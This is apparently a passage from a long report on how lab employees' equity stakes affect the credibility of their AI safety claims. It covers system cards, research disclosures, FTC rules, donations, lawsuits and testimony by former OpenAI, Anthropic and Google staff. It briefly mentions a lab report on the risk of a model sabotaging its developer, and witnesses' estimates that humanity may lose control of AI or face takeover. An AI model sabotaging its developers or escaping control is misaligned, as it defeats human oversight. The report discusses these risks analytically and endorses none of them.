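Amodei also wrote about government and speed in other essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside the labs and for companies and countries to coordinate how fast they advance. Anthropic listed its shares two months later. His stake was unusually relevant when he published the essay because investors were about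 to put a public price on the company he proposed to slow down along with its rivals.

Amodei's position is easier to judge than that of most employees. He is publicly known to run Anthropic, and investors can look up his holding because the disclosure rule that will apply to Altman already applied to him. A researcher a few levels below him may own enough equity to retire on without any public document showing it.

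### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report that a lab publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities and faults and the tests the lab ran. In a risk report, the lab argues at greater length that the remaining danger is acceptable. Both carry the company's name, so readers already know that the publisher profits if the model goes on sale.

Employees' stakes become relevant when a lab uses their opinions as evidence, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's safety policy imposed further obligations once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. As part of its case that Opus 4.6 could not, the company surveyed 16 employees, and none thought the model could replace such a researcher. The card reports their answers but not their stakes.

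Most of the 16 respondents probably held equity, because Anthropic grants it widely. They were also among the few people who had used the model enough to have an informed opinion, so a survey of outsiders without stakes would have been less useful. Anthropic could have stated how many of the respondents owned its equity, or asked outside evaluators the same question for comparison.

Anthropic released an internal and an external review of its October 2025 report, its first on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer. The internal review came from its alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to look for holes in the company's safety arguments, and the external one came from METR, a testing organisation. Readers could see which reviewers worked for Anthropic. But outside reviewers can own lab equity too, as Beth Barnes did before she sold hers, so an external reviewer may still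 have a financial stake in a lab.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and to say how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to say whether the assessors own shares.

### Research papers and the rules of conferences

The usual measure of commercial interest in AI papers is the author's employer. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, applied it to 58,687 papers on language technology from venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of these, 27.65 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation, and the share exceeded a third in 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg counted every such affiliation as a conflict of interest but stressed that having a conflict does not mean acting on it.

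The method suits a study of thousands of papers, but it cannot detect equity. It misses the conflict of a professor who owns shares in a lab but lists only a university, and it assigns a conflict to a company intern who has no shares. The ACL did not require authors to declare conflicts, and Bosten and Kleinberg proposed adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission form.

Sometimes an article on AI policy omits even its authors' company affiliations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines one whose 17 authors argued that strict AI rules should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of them had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together.ai. After publication, the authors added a note that several of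 them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them or the companies.

Casper and his co-authors called the ties "conveniently hidden". That goes further than their evidence, because academics often list only a university out of habit, and anyone could look up the posts these five held. But they are right that a legislator might have read the article differently on learning that some of its authors had founded companies the rules could affect.

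Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required accepted papers to declare their funding and their authors' "competing interests", which it defines as related financial activities outside the submitted work. Equity in a lab whose model the paper evaluates fits that description. The declaration appears only in the final version, because reviewers must not know who wrote a paper, so it can inform readers but cannot affect acceptance. ICML, a conference of similar standing, collects authors' institutional ties mainly to avoid sending papers to reviewers who are their colleagues. That process records where people work and does not disclose their shares to readers.

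These rules therefore apply to safety claims in papers at venues that have them. But the labs publish many of their safety findings only on their own websites or as preprints, where authors choose what to declare.

Declaring equity would also leave some company influence undisclosed. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that technology companies usually have to approve their scientists' work before publication. It also finds that studies involving Meta used different statistical standards. Company researchers accepted a lenient threshold when they measured benefits to users' well-being, while a collaboration studying possible harm to elections corrected its results more strictly. One election result was no longer significant after the correction, though it would have been under the ordinary threshold. The stricter method may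 have been the better one, but a declaration of shares would not have alerted readers to the difference.

### When does an employee's praise count as advertising?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, publishes guides on endorsements. Under the guides, anyone who endorses a product must disclose a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. One example in the guides is an employee who praises her company's music player on a message board without saying where she works. FTC staff have also advised that naming an employer on a profile page is not enough, because many people who see a post never look at the profile.

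How this applies to a lab's staff depends on what they are promoting. If an OpenAI engineer posts on her own account that the company's new model is the safest chatbot for children and that parents should subscribe, she is endorsing a product and should say in the post that she works for OpenAI. She probably does not have to add that she owns equity, since people expect employees to benefit when their company does well.

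If a lab employee who posts about safety leaves, keeps her vested shares and writes the same post a year later, readers no longer have any reason to expect a financial connection. The case for disclosing the shares is then stronger, even though her stake has not changed.

Suppose that, while still employed, she writes that all the labs, including her own, are moving too fast to keep control of their systems. The guides do not cover her, however large her stake, because she is not promoting a product. Nor do they cover signing a petition to the government or answering a senator's questions. They do not cover system cards either, because an endorsement has to look like the opinion of someone other than the advertiser, and a system card is openly the company's own account. The general ban on deceptive claims still applies to system cards.

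Some posts are hard to classify, such as an employee's essay arguing that her lab tests its models more carefully than its competitors do. A business customer choosing a supplier could treat the essay as a recommendation, while a policy researcher would read it as part of a debate. The FTC's guides are also only its interpretation of the law against deceptive practices, so the commission would still have to prove that a particular post misled consumers.

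### Political donations

OpenAI's staff also spend their own money on opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. Leading the Future runs a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The group opposes state rules it thinks would hold back innovation and says it supports federal ones.

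Seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival of the super PAC Leading the Future that backs candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and $28,000 directly to three candidates. Bores narrowly lost his race for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups favouring regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him.

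The Brockmans had given more than 100 times as much as the seven employees combined. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, while Leading the Future's super PAC had raised nearly $76 million. Cerón Uribe and three other named donors, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, also signed the Pacing the Frontier letter that month.

At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future. OpenAI later said that Brockman had donated personally and that it did not control the network. Donating personally does not separate his interests from the company's, because a co-founder's wealth can depend on both the rules and the share price. Brockman has since dropped plans to give a further $25 million, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From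 Within* (2026), which relayed an Axios report.

US election law requires committees to report the occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. Voters can therefore see that Brockman and Cerón Uribe work for OpenAI. The filings do not show how much OpenAI equity either man owns, or whether he sold any to fund his donations.

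## What do former lab employees say about their stakes when they testify, sue or campaign?

People who leave a lab often keep their vested equity, but an audience cannot tell from the label "former employee" whether someone did. Outsiders usually cannot look it up, since even listed companies do not publish what individual researchers own. Most of what the public knows about former employees' stakes therefore comes from interviews, and reporters do not always say whether the person volunteered the information or was asked for it.

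### Jacob Coxon

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. On 8 September he resigned in a thread on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

The next day he talked about his equity in an interview with Mills of Axios. He had left Anthropic two months before the vesting cliff. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He also said he still held equity in OpenAI. Mills did not report whether he volunteered either fact.

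With his remark about the valuation, Coxon was responding to a common suspicion that lab employees' frightening claims make a company's products sound powerful and so attract investors. He could no longer profit from Anthropic in that way. But investors excited about AI tend to bid up several labs at once, so a warning that worked as marketing could also have raised the value of his OpenAI equity. Readers of the interview could work this out because it reported both holdings.

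Coxon has not published the size of the Anthropic grant he gave up. If it vested quarterly over four years, an eighth would have become his in early November, less than two weeks before the shares began trading. He said the cost had barely affected his decision.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This is in tension with his claim that the company was not acting responsibly. He explained that he feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. If his OpenAI stake had made him want to damage OpenAI's closest rival, he would have had little reason to say that he had seen no such compromise.

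In November, Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, publicly asked Coxon why he had not given up his OpenAI shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He accepted that giving up the shares would help him take the moral high ground, and said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested that Reich could also stop asking. Reich called that a dodge, and Coxon agreed.

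Coxon was unusually frank about his motive but did not disclose the size of his stake. A stake of $20,000 would hardly matter to a well-paid researcher, while $5 million might mean he never had to work again. He could hold the larger amount, since he joined OpenAI in 2023, before its valuation rose several times over. But he may have sold shares in the company's 2024 or 2025 tender offers.

He also told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab. If he does, he will probably receive new equity. That prospect is too vague to matter much, but his present holdings are not his only possible financial interest.

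Some of Coxon's critics allege a different motive, describing his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that suits the biggest companies, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by Hindustan Times. If regulation did shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, Coxon's shares could gain from it. He told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Nonprofits that had warned about AI for years quickly amplified his statements, but they would be expected to do so with or without a plot.

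### Todor Markov and the brief that the court refused

Coxon had left both labs when he spoke. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, was working for Anthropic when he joined a legal campaign against his old employer.

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal court in California to accept an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. They supported Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit business, arguing that OpenAI would violate its mission if its non-profit parent gave up control. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them.

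Markov attached a personal declaration in which he called Sam Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about the exit agreements. On the day of the filing, he also told a Fortune reporter in a direct message that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Goldman (2025) reports the exchange in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* but does not say whether the reporter had asked about his finances.

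Markov disclosed what share of his savings his stake made up, but not its dollar value. The share may be more useful for judging a conflict of interest, because a $500,000 stake can be most of one researcher's wealth and a small part of another's.

NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* reported that the 12 former employees said in their filing that they had "a significant interest in this litigation". Courts expect outsiders to explain their interest in a case, and the signers' explanation was that they had helped shape OpenAI's mission and structure. That passage doesn't show whether they owned equity, or how much.

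Kokotajlo kept his units in 2024, and Hilton said that year that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but either could have sold before the filing. It is unknown whether the remaining nine (Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu) held any equity at the time.

Any signer who owned units was opposing a change that could have made those units more valuable. Payouts on the units were capped, as National Law Review explains, whereas ordinary stock has no such cap. OpenAI also had to complete the reorganisation by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank.

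OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the brief by noting that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, and Goldman named Markov as one of them. If OpenAI lost its funding or spent a year in legal trouble, Anthropic might win customers and researchers from it, which would benefit any employee who held Anthropic shares. Markov told Fortune what he would lose on OpenAI, but how much Anthropic equity he held is unknown.

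Whether someone in his position gains or loses overall depends on the size of each holding. Suppose a researcher owns OpenAI units worth $1 million and Anthropic options worth $400,000. Suppose also, with invented percentages, that a court blocks the reorganisation, OpenAI's value falls by 25 per cent, and her Anthropic options rise by 10 per cent as investors switch. She loses $250,000 and gains $40,000, a net loss of $210,000. If her holdings were the other way round, she would lose $100,000 on OpenAI and gain $100,000 on Anthropic, and so break even. Still, Anthropic would have to gain a great deal from OpenAI's trouble to offset the loss on a large OpenAI holding, so Markov was probably right that he stood to lose overall.

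The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before her. Her stated reasons did not concern anyone's equity. She had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, an advocacy group, which argued that the change would harm the public. The former employees' brief mostly recounted meetings, memos and promises, which courts usually hear about from witnesses under oath. Because she refused it, the brief never became part of the record, and OpenAI's lawyers had no occasion to question its signers about their holdings.

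OpenAI went ahead with the reorganisation. In spring 2026 a jury found against Musk because he had sued too late, without deciding whether his allegations were true. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion at the time of the brief to $852 billion in August 2026, so if Markov kept his equity, he is richer because the side he supported lost.

### Not For Private Gain

On 23 April 2025, twelve days after the brief, more than 30 people published an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's reorganisation, whose terms both officials had to approve. Nine signers were former OpenAI employees. Five of them, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry, had also joined the brief. The other four were Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman,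 2025) described the nine signers' former roles but not their holdings.

OpenAI again said that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic. The organisers replied that none of the letter's former OpenAI staff did. OpenAI seems to have reused a line that was correct for the brief without checking it against the new list. The error was small, but it misled readers about the kind of interest OpenAI was asking them to consider.

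OpenAI never mentioned its critics' shares in these statements, though it knew better than anyone which of them held any. It may have wanted to respect their privacy. Mentioning the shares would also have gained it little, because any equity the critics held gave them a reason to want the reorganisation to succeed, which would have made their opposition look more sincere. The section "Would a stake bias its holder toward reassurance or toward alarm?" discusses how much weight to give statements that go against the speaker's financial interest.

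The attorneys general let the reorganisation go ahead on conditions. In its November 2025 assessment, Not For Private Gain welcomed their recognition that the interests of shareholders and the public conflict in company decisions about safety and security. It regretted that the rule putting OpenAI's mission first did not explicitly cover other decisions, such as lobbying. Any of the nine signers who had kept their units became shareholders that autumn, so they had campaigned for limits on shareholders like themselves. Their holdings are unknown, apart from what Kokotajlo and Hilton said in 2024.

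### Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and later its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He left in October 2024 after more than six years and published his reasons.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave financial conflict of interest as one of his reasons for leaving. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of such conflicts, and that he had tried to be impartial but was sure some bias had crept in. He also wanted more time for research across the whole industry and more freedom to publish. He thought a company was entitled to some limits on publication, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. And he believed he had already given the company's leaders most of the advice he had to give.

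Brundage expected leaving to make his warnings more persuasive. He believed that policymakers needed to act faster, and he had noticed that people often dismissed such claims as hype when companies made them. That argument would be stronger if he had also given up or sold his OpenAI equity, but the post does not say whether he did. It does discuss another financial tie. OpenAI had offered him funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and had promised not to require review of his publications in return. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

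Brundage was careful in his post about money he might receive in future, but he didn't say whether he still owned OpenAI equity. The omission is understandable in a long post about career plans, and he may have had no equity left. Many people with six years at OpenAI would have had a large vested holding by then, but it is not known whether he kept any.

In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits of the leading labs (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Part of its $7.5 million in funding came from employees of AI companies. Brundage said these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

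These donations connect AVERI indirectly to lab equity. An employee whose wealth is mostly in a lab's shares can give more when the share price rises, and an audit could lower that price. The connection would be worrying if a few such donors supplied most of AVERI's budget, but it is unknown what fraction they supplied.

### The researcher who could not sell

Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI employee, has disclosed that he still had about $700,000 of OpenAI equity when he spoke to Roytburg (2026) in *'I'm just stuck'*, published at the end of July. He said he left after eight months because he had realised how overvalued the AI labs were.

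Ho could not freely sell his shares, and OpenAI's rules also barred the usual alternatives. OpenAI warns that unauthorised sales of its equity break its transfer restrictions and may invalidate the equity. The warning also covers forward contracts, in which a holder agrees now to hand over shares or their value later. A holder who expected the shares to fall therefore had no permitted way to lock in the current price until the company held a tender offer.

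Whether Ho was eligible for OpenAI's August sale, shortly after the interview, and whether he sold, is unknown.

Ho's complaint was about the companies' valuations, not the safety of their models, but his case affects how to read former employees who speak about safety. If a critic in Ho's position still holds shares, that does not show that he secretly expects the company to thrive, though listeners may take it that way. The inference is more reasonable if the critic could have sold shares in a tender offer and did not.

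Many people who resign and warn the public have not said what they own, at least not prominently. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not explain exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, went public the same week. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in August and later wrote that humanity might not survive the labs' race. It is not known what equity any of the three holds. METR has reason to care about Benton's holdings, and the section "Can the conflict be reduced by disclosure, cash pay, donation or sale?" covers the rules at such organisations.

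### Investments made after leaving

A person can also acquire a new stake in AI after leaving a lab. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would have to take control of the effort to build it safely. He also started an investment firm of the same name, which bets on companies he expects to gain from AI's progress.

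Investors in Aschenbrenner's fund make money if he is right about how fast AI will advance, and publicity for his forecasts may bring in more of them. Calling him a "former OpenAI researcher" leaves out that interest. But his position is more open than Coxon's or Brundage's in one respect, because US rules require managers of more than $100 million in listed shares to report them every quarter. Anyone can therefore look up a large part of what his fund owns.

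He may also have an interest through his wife, Avital Balwit, who is Dario Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, according to the Journal's profile of Coxon. The size of any Anthropic stake she holds is unknown. Holden Karnofsky had a similar family connection and disclosed it in the relevant essay.

### Testimony to the Senate and the New York City Council

An interview or an essay leaves it to the speaker to bring up equity. At a hearing, the legislators can ask.

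On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked at or overseen AI companies testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said that weak security had at times left hundreds of engineers able to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta; and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google before joining Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

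No exchange about the four witnesses' holdings became as well known as Altman's "no equity" answer. The House of Representatives requires private witnesses to disclose relevant federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but this would not reveal an employee's shares, and the rule does not apply in the Senate.

The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October 2026 to consider a package of AI bills. It was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part. Coxon testified voluntarily. The Council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and it rarely issues subpoenas, according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

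Coxon told the Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the companies were unusually likely to think they had solved a safety problem when they had only patched it. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He had resigned in June after failing to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon that he said placed no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

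| Witness | Hearing | Connection to the labs | Equity when testifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Senate, 2024 | Former OpenAI employee | Unknown |
| Helen Toner | Senate, 2024 | Former OpenAI director | Unknown, though OpenAI said its independent directors held none |
| David Evan Harris | Senate, 2024 | Former Meta employee | Unknown |
| Margaret Mitchell | Senate, 2024 | Former Google employee, then at Hugging Face | Unknown |
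| Jacob Coxon | New York, 2026 | Former OpenAI and Anthropic employee | OpenAI equity of undisclosed value, none vested at Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | New York, 2026 | Former OpenAI employee | Kept vested OpenAI equity in 2024, later holding unknown |
| Alex Turner | New York, 2026 | Former Google DeepMind employee | Unknown |

Mills noted that researchers who left Google over safety had presumably done so after their stock vested. Turner may well have received Alphabet shares, but they are easy to sell, so his years at the company are weak evidence of what he still owned in October.

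Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, pressed them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a 1 per cent chance would be as unacceptable as a 20 per cent chance. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. Members also asked about remarks Altman had made in an interview and about the safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed.

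Neither that report nor the one by Dugan, of the Wall Street Journal, mentions anyone asking a witness about equity. A member may still have asked, since the hearing was to include 14 panels and dozens of speakers. The paperwork probably didn't reveal equity either, since the card that people usually fill in to speak at the Council has fields for their name and address, whom they represent and whether they support the bill.

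Logan Graham, who tests Anthropic's models for national security threats, told the Council that the company welcomed "smart regulation". Anthropic listed its shares about six weeks later. His listeners could tell that he spoke for the company, but the size of his stake is unknown, so they could not tell whether a delay to the listing would have cost him a few thousand dollars or many millions.

One of the bills would let whistleblowers receive part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, which could give future witnesses a financial interest besides equity. Suppose a former employee has $200,000 of a lab's shares and reports a violation that leads to a $5 million fine. If the law gave her a tenth, she would receive $500,000, more than twice the value of her shares. If she later urged legislators to raise the fines, a disclosure form that covered only shares would leave out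 her larger interest. Coxon might never qualify for such a payment. He says he isn't a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

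## Would a stake bias its holder toward reassurance or toward alarm?

People who distrust lab employees because of their equity disagree about the direction of the bias. Some expect a shareholder to play down the dangers of AI, because a delayed model or a strict law would make her shares worth less. Others expect her to exaggerate the dangers, because frightening claims make the company's products sound powerful and may bring in rules that hurt its competitors. Coxon was answering the charge of exaggeration when he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Kokotajlo and his co-signers expressed the opposite worry in 2024, writing that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight.

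### How much money depends on a statement?

The financial pull on a speaker is the product of three numbers:

*pull = stake × change in its value if people act on the statement × chance that the statement makes them act*

Suppose a researcher owns $2 million of her lab's shares and supports a limit on training that would cut the lab's value by 20 per cent. She would lose $400,000 if the limit took effect. But if she only signs an open letter with a thousand other people, her signature is very unlikely to bring that about. Even if it had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, which is a generous estimate, her expected loss from signing would be $4,000.

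Now suppose she evaluates models for the lab, and that a verdict of "unsafe" has a 30 per cent chance of stopping a release. If stopping it would lower the share price by the same 20 per cent, the verdict would cost her $120,000 on average. She owns the same shares in both cases, but her financial incentive as an evaluator is 30 times as strong.

A fall of 20 per cent is realistic for a lab that grows more slowly than investors expect. In October 2026 Anthropic told investors that its quarterly revenue had risen 45 per cent, after more than doubling the quarter before. Some of them then discussed a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion they had expected, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. However, technology shares were falling generally at the time.

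The bias changes direction if the statement raises the share price or if the speaker owns shares in a rival. The price rises in this table are invented.

| What she does | What she owns | Change in value if people act | Chance | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a letter calling for limits on her lab | $2 million of her lab | −20% | 1% | −$4,000 |
| Judges her lab's model unsafe | $2 million of her lab | −20% | 30% | −$120,000 |
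| Makes a frightening claim that excites investors | $2 million of her lab | +10% | 1% | +$2,000 |
| Judges another lab's model unsafe | $2 million of its rival | +5% | 30% | +$30,000 |

A single warning can both attract investors and make restrictions more likely. The woman who signs the letter expects to lose 0.2 per cent of her stake (1 per cent of 20 per cent), so she gains overall if the publicity raises the share price by more than that. The evaluator expects to lose 6 per cent, and she gets no publicity because she reports privately to her managers. The theory that equity makes people alarmist is therefore more believable for essays and interviews than for safety evaluations. The theory that it makes them reassuring is strongest where a release depends on the speaker's conclusion.

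Few people would do this sum before speaking, and nobody knows the true chances, but it still shows that a modest stake gives an ordinary signatory little reason to distort an opinion. By contrast, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $40 million on average from a statement with a 1 per cent chance of causing the same 20 per cent fall.

### The case that equity makes people reassuring

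Investors value labs on expected growth, so shareholders have a lot to lose from a slowdown. On its second day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, a price that one fund manager said "assumes years of rapid growth" (Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

A shareholder can protect that price without lying, by saying less. In his resignation posts, which Dalmacija Danas published in Croatian in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, Coxon wrote that many executives and leading researchers choose careful words in public to sound reasonable, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is the most direct first-hand claim that insiders understate the danger. Outsiders can't check private conversations, though, and insiders may have reasons other than money to sound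 measured, such as a belief that calm language persuades politicians better.

Money could also change what people believe. In his second essay on pacing, published in December 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position". Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology by claiming that a responsible company can do it safely and pull its competitors towards better practices. That justification would fail if careful management couldn't control the risk. Every employee who has accepted the company's shares has a similar, though smaller, incentive to believe that it can.

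thezvi agreed that careless developers could make the risks much worse, so he did not think Amodei's position was simply false. A person's motive for holding a belief gives others a reason to check it, but it is not evidence against the belief.

Someone can also be alarmed about AI and reassuring about her own employer. According to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried. But he objected that a company that worries about the problem and keeps building makes the problem look solvable, and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build. If he is right, the bias would show up in employees' answers about whether their own lab should stop, and counting how often they mention catastrophe would miss it.

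The last part of the argument does not depend on bias. A *selection effect* is a difference between groups that comes from who joins or leaves them, not from how membership changes people. If the most frightened employees resign, those who remain will be calmer on average, even if their shares have never influenced anyone. Selection can also make a lab's staff more worried. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and if such practices attract worried people, the staff will be more worried on average.

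### The case that equity makes people alarmist

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology start-ups, applied the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI regulation in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World" (Andreessen 2023). When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and freely available models.

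This is usually called *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applied his argument to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sam Altman faced the same suspicion early on. Fortune (2023) noted that he opposed regulatory capture but had also recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of ability.

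On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written that his industry was growing powerful systems it did not fully understand.

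Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture*. A week later came a longer reply from Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He made three points about the company's interests:

- California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, was written to exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
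- Tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.
- Anthropic had given up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 was designed to crush small companies. The point about customers is weaker, because most start-ups that buy Claude build products on it, while a regulatory capture strategy would target start-ups building competing models. Refusing Chinese customers did cost Anthropic money, although the company would also benefit from the chip controls Amodei favours.

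Critics revised the charge after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, pointed out that he had asked for transparency and outside audits but had not mentioned product liability. An audit costs a large company and a small one roughly the same, while liability grows with the harm a product does. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, based on its third-quarter pace of about $67 billion a year. A company that had just passed the $500 million threshold would spend 10 per cent.

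That reasoning works for small competitors, but the article named Meta as the most exposed one, and Meta made more than $60 billion in profit the year before. Meta could easily afford audit fees, but restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might hurt it because it publishes such models. Amodei said in July that he had "never advocated" banning them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). However, Anthropic had not signed a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others urging Washington not to restrict them.

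Talk of danger may also work as advertising. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview, which it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave only selected partners, including the government, access to the model. Alberto argued in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that this was the company's most persuasive lobbying tool. Within weeks the Trump administration, which had opposed AI rules, was considering a government review of new models, though it later made the plan voluntary. Restricting access costs sales, but it also makes those left out curious about the model. Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

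According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei's warnings were feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres and, he feared, made business harder for AI companies. If he is right, an employee who repeats those warnings is lowering the value of her own shares.

Anthropic's rising valuation cannot settle the disagreement. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, and at $965 billion in May, according to Realtid's *Investerare prutar på Anthropic*. Its executives issued warnings throughout, but its sales were also growing, and revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than three and a half times the total for 2025. A month after Amodei's most dramatic warning, investors cut the valuation they had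 in mind because sales growth had slowed.

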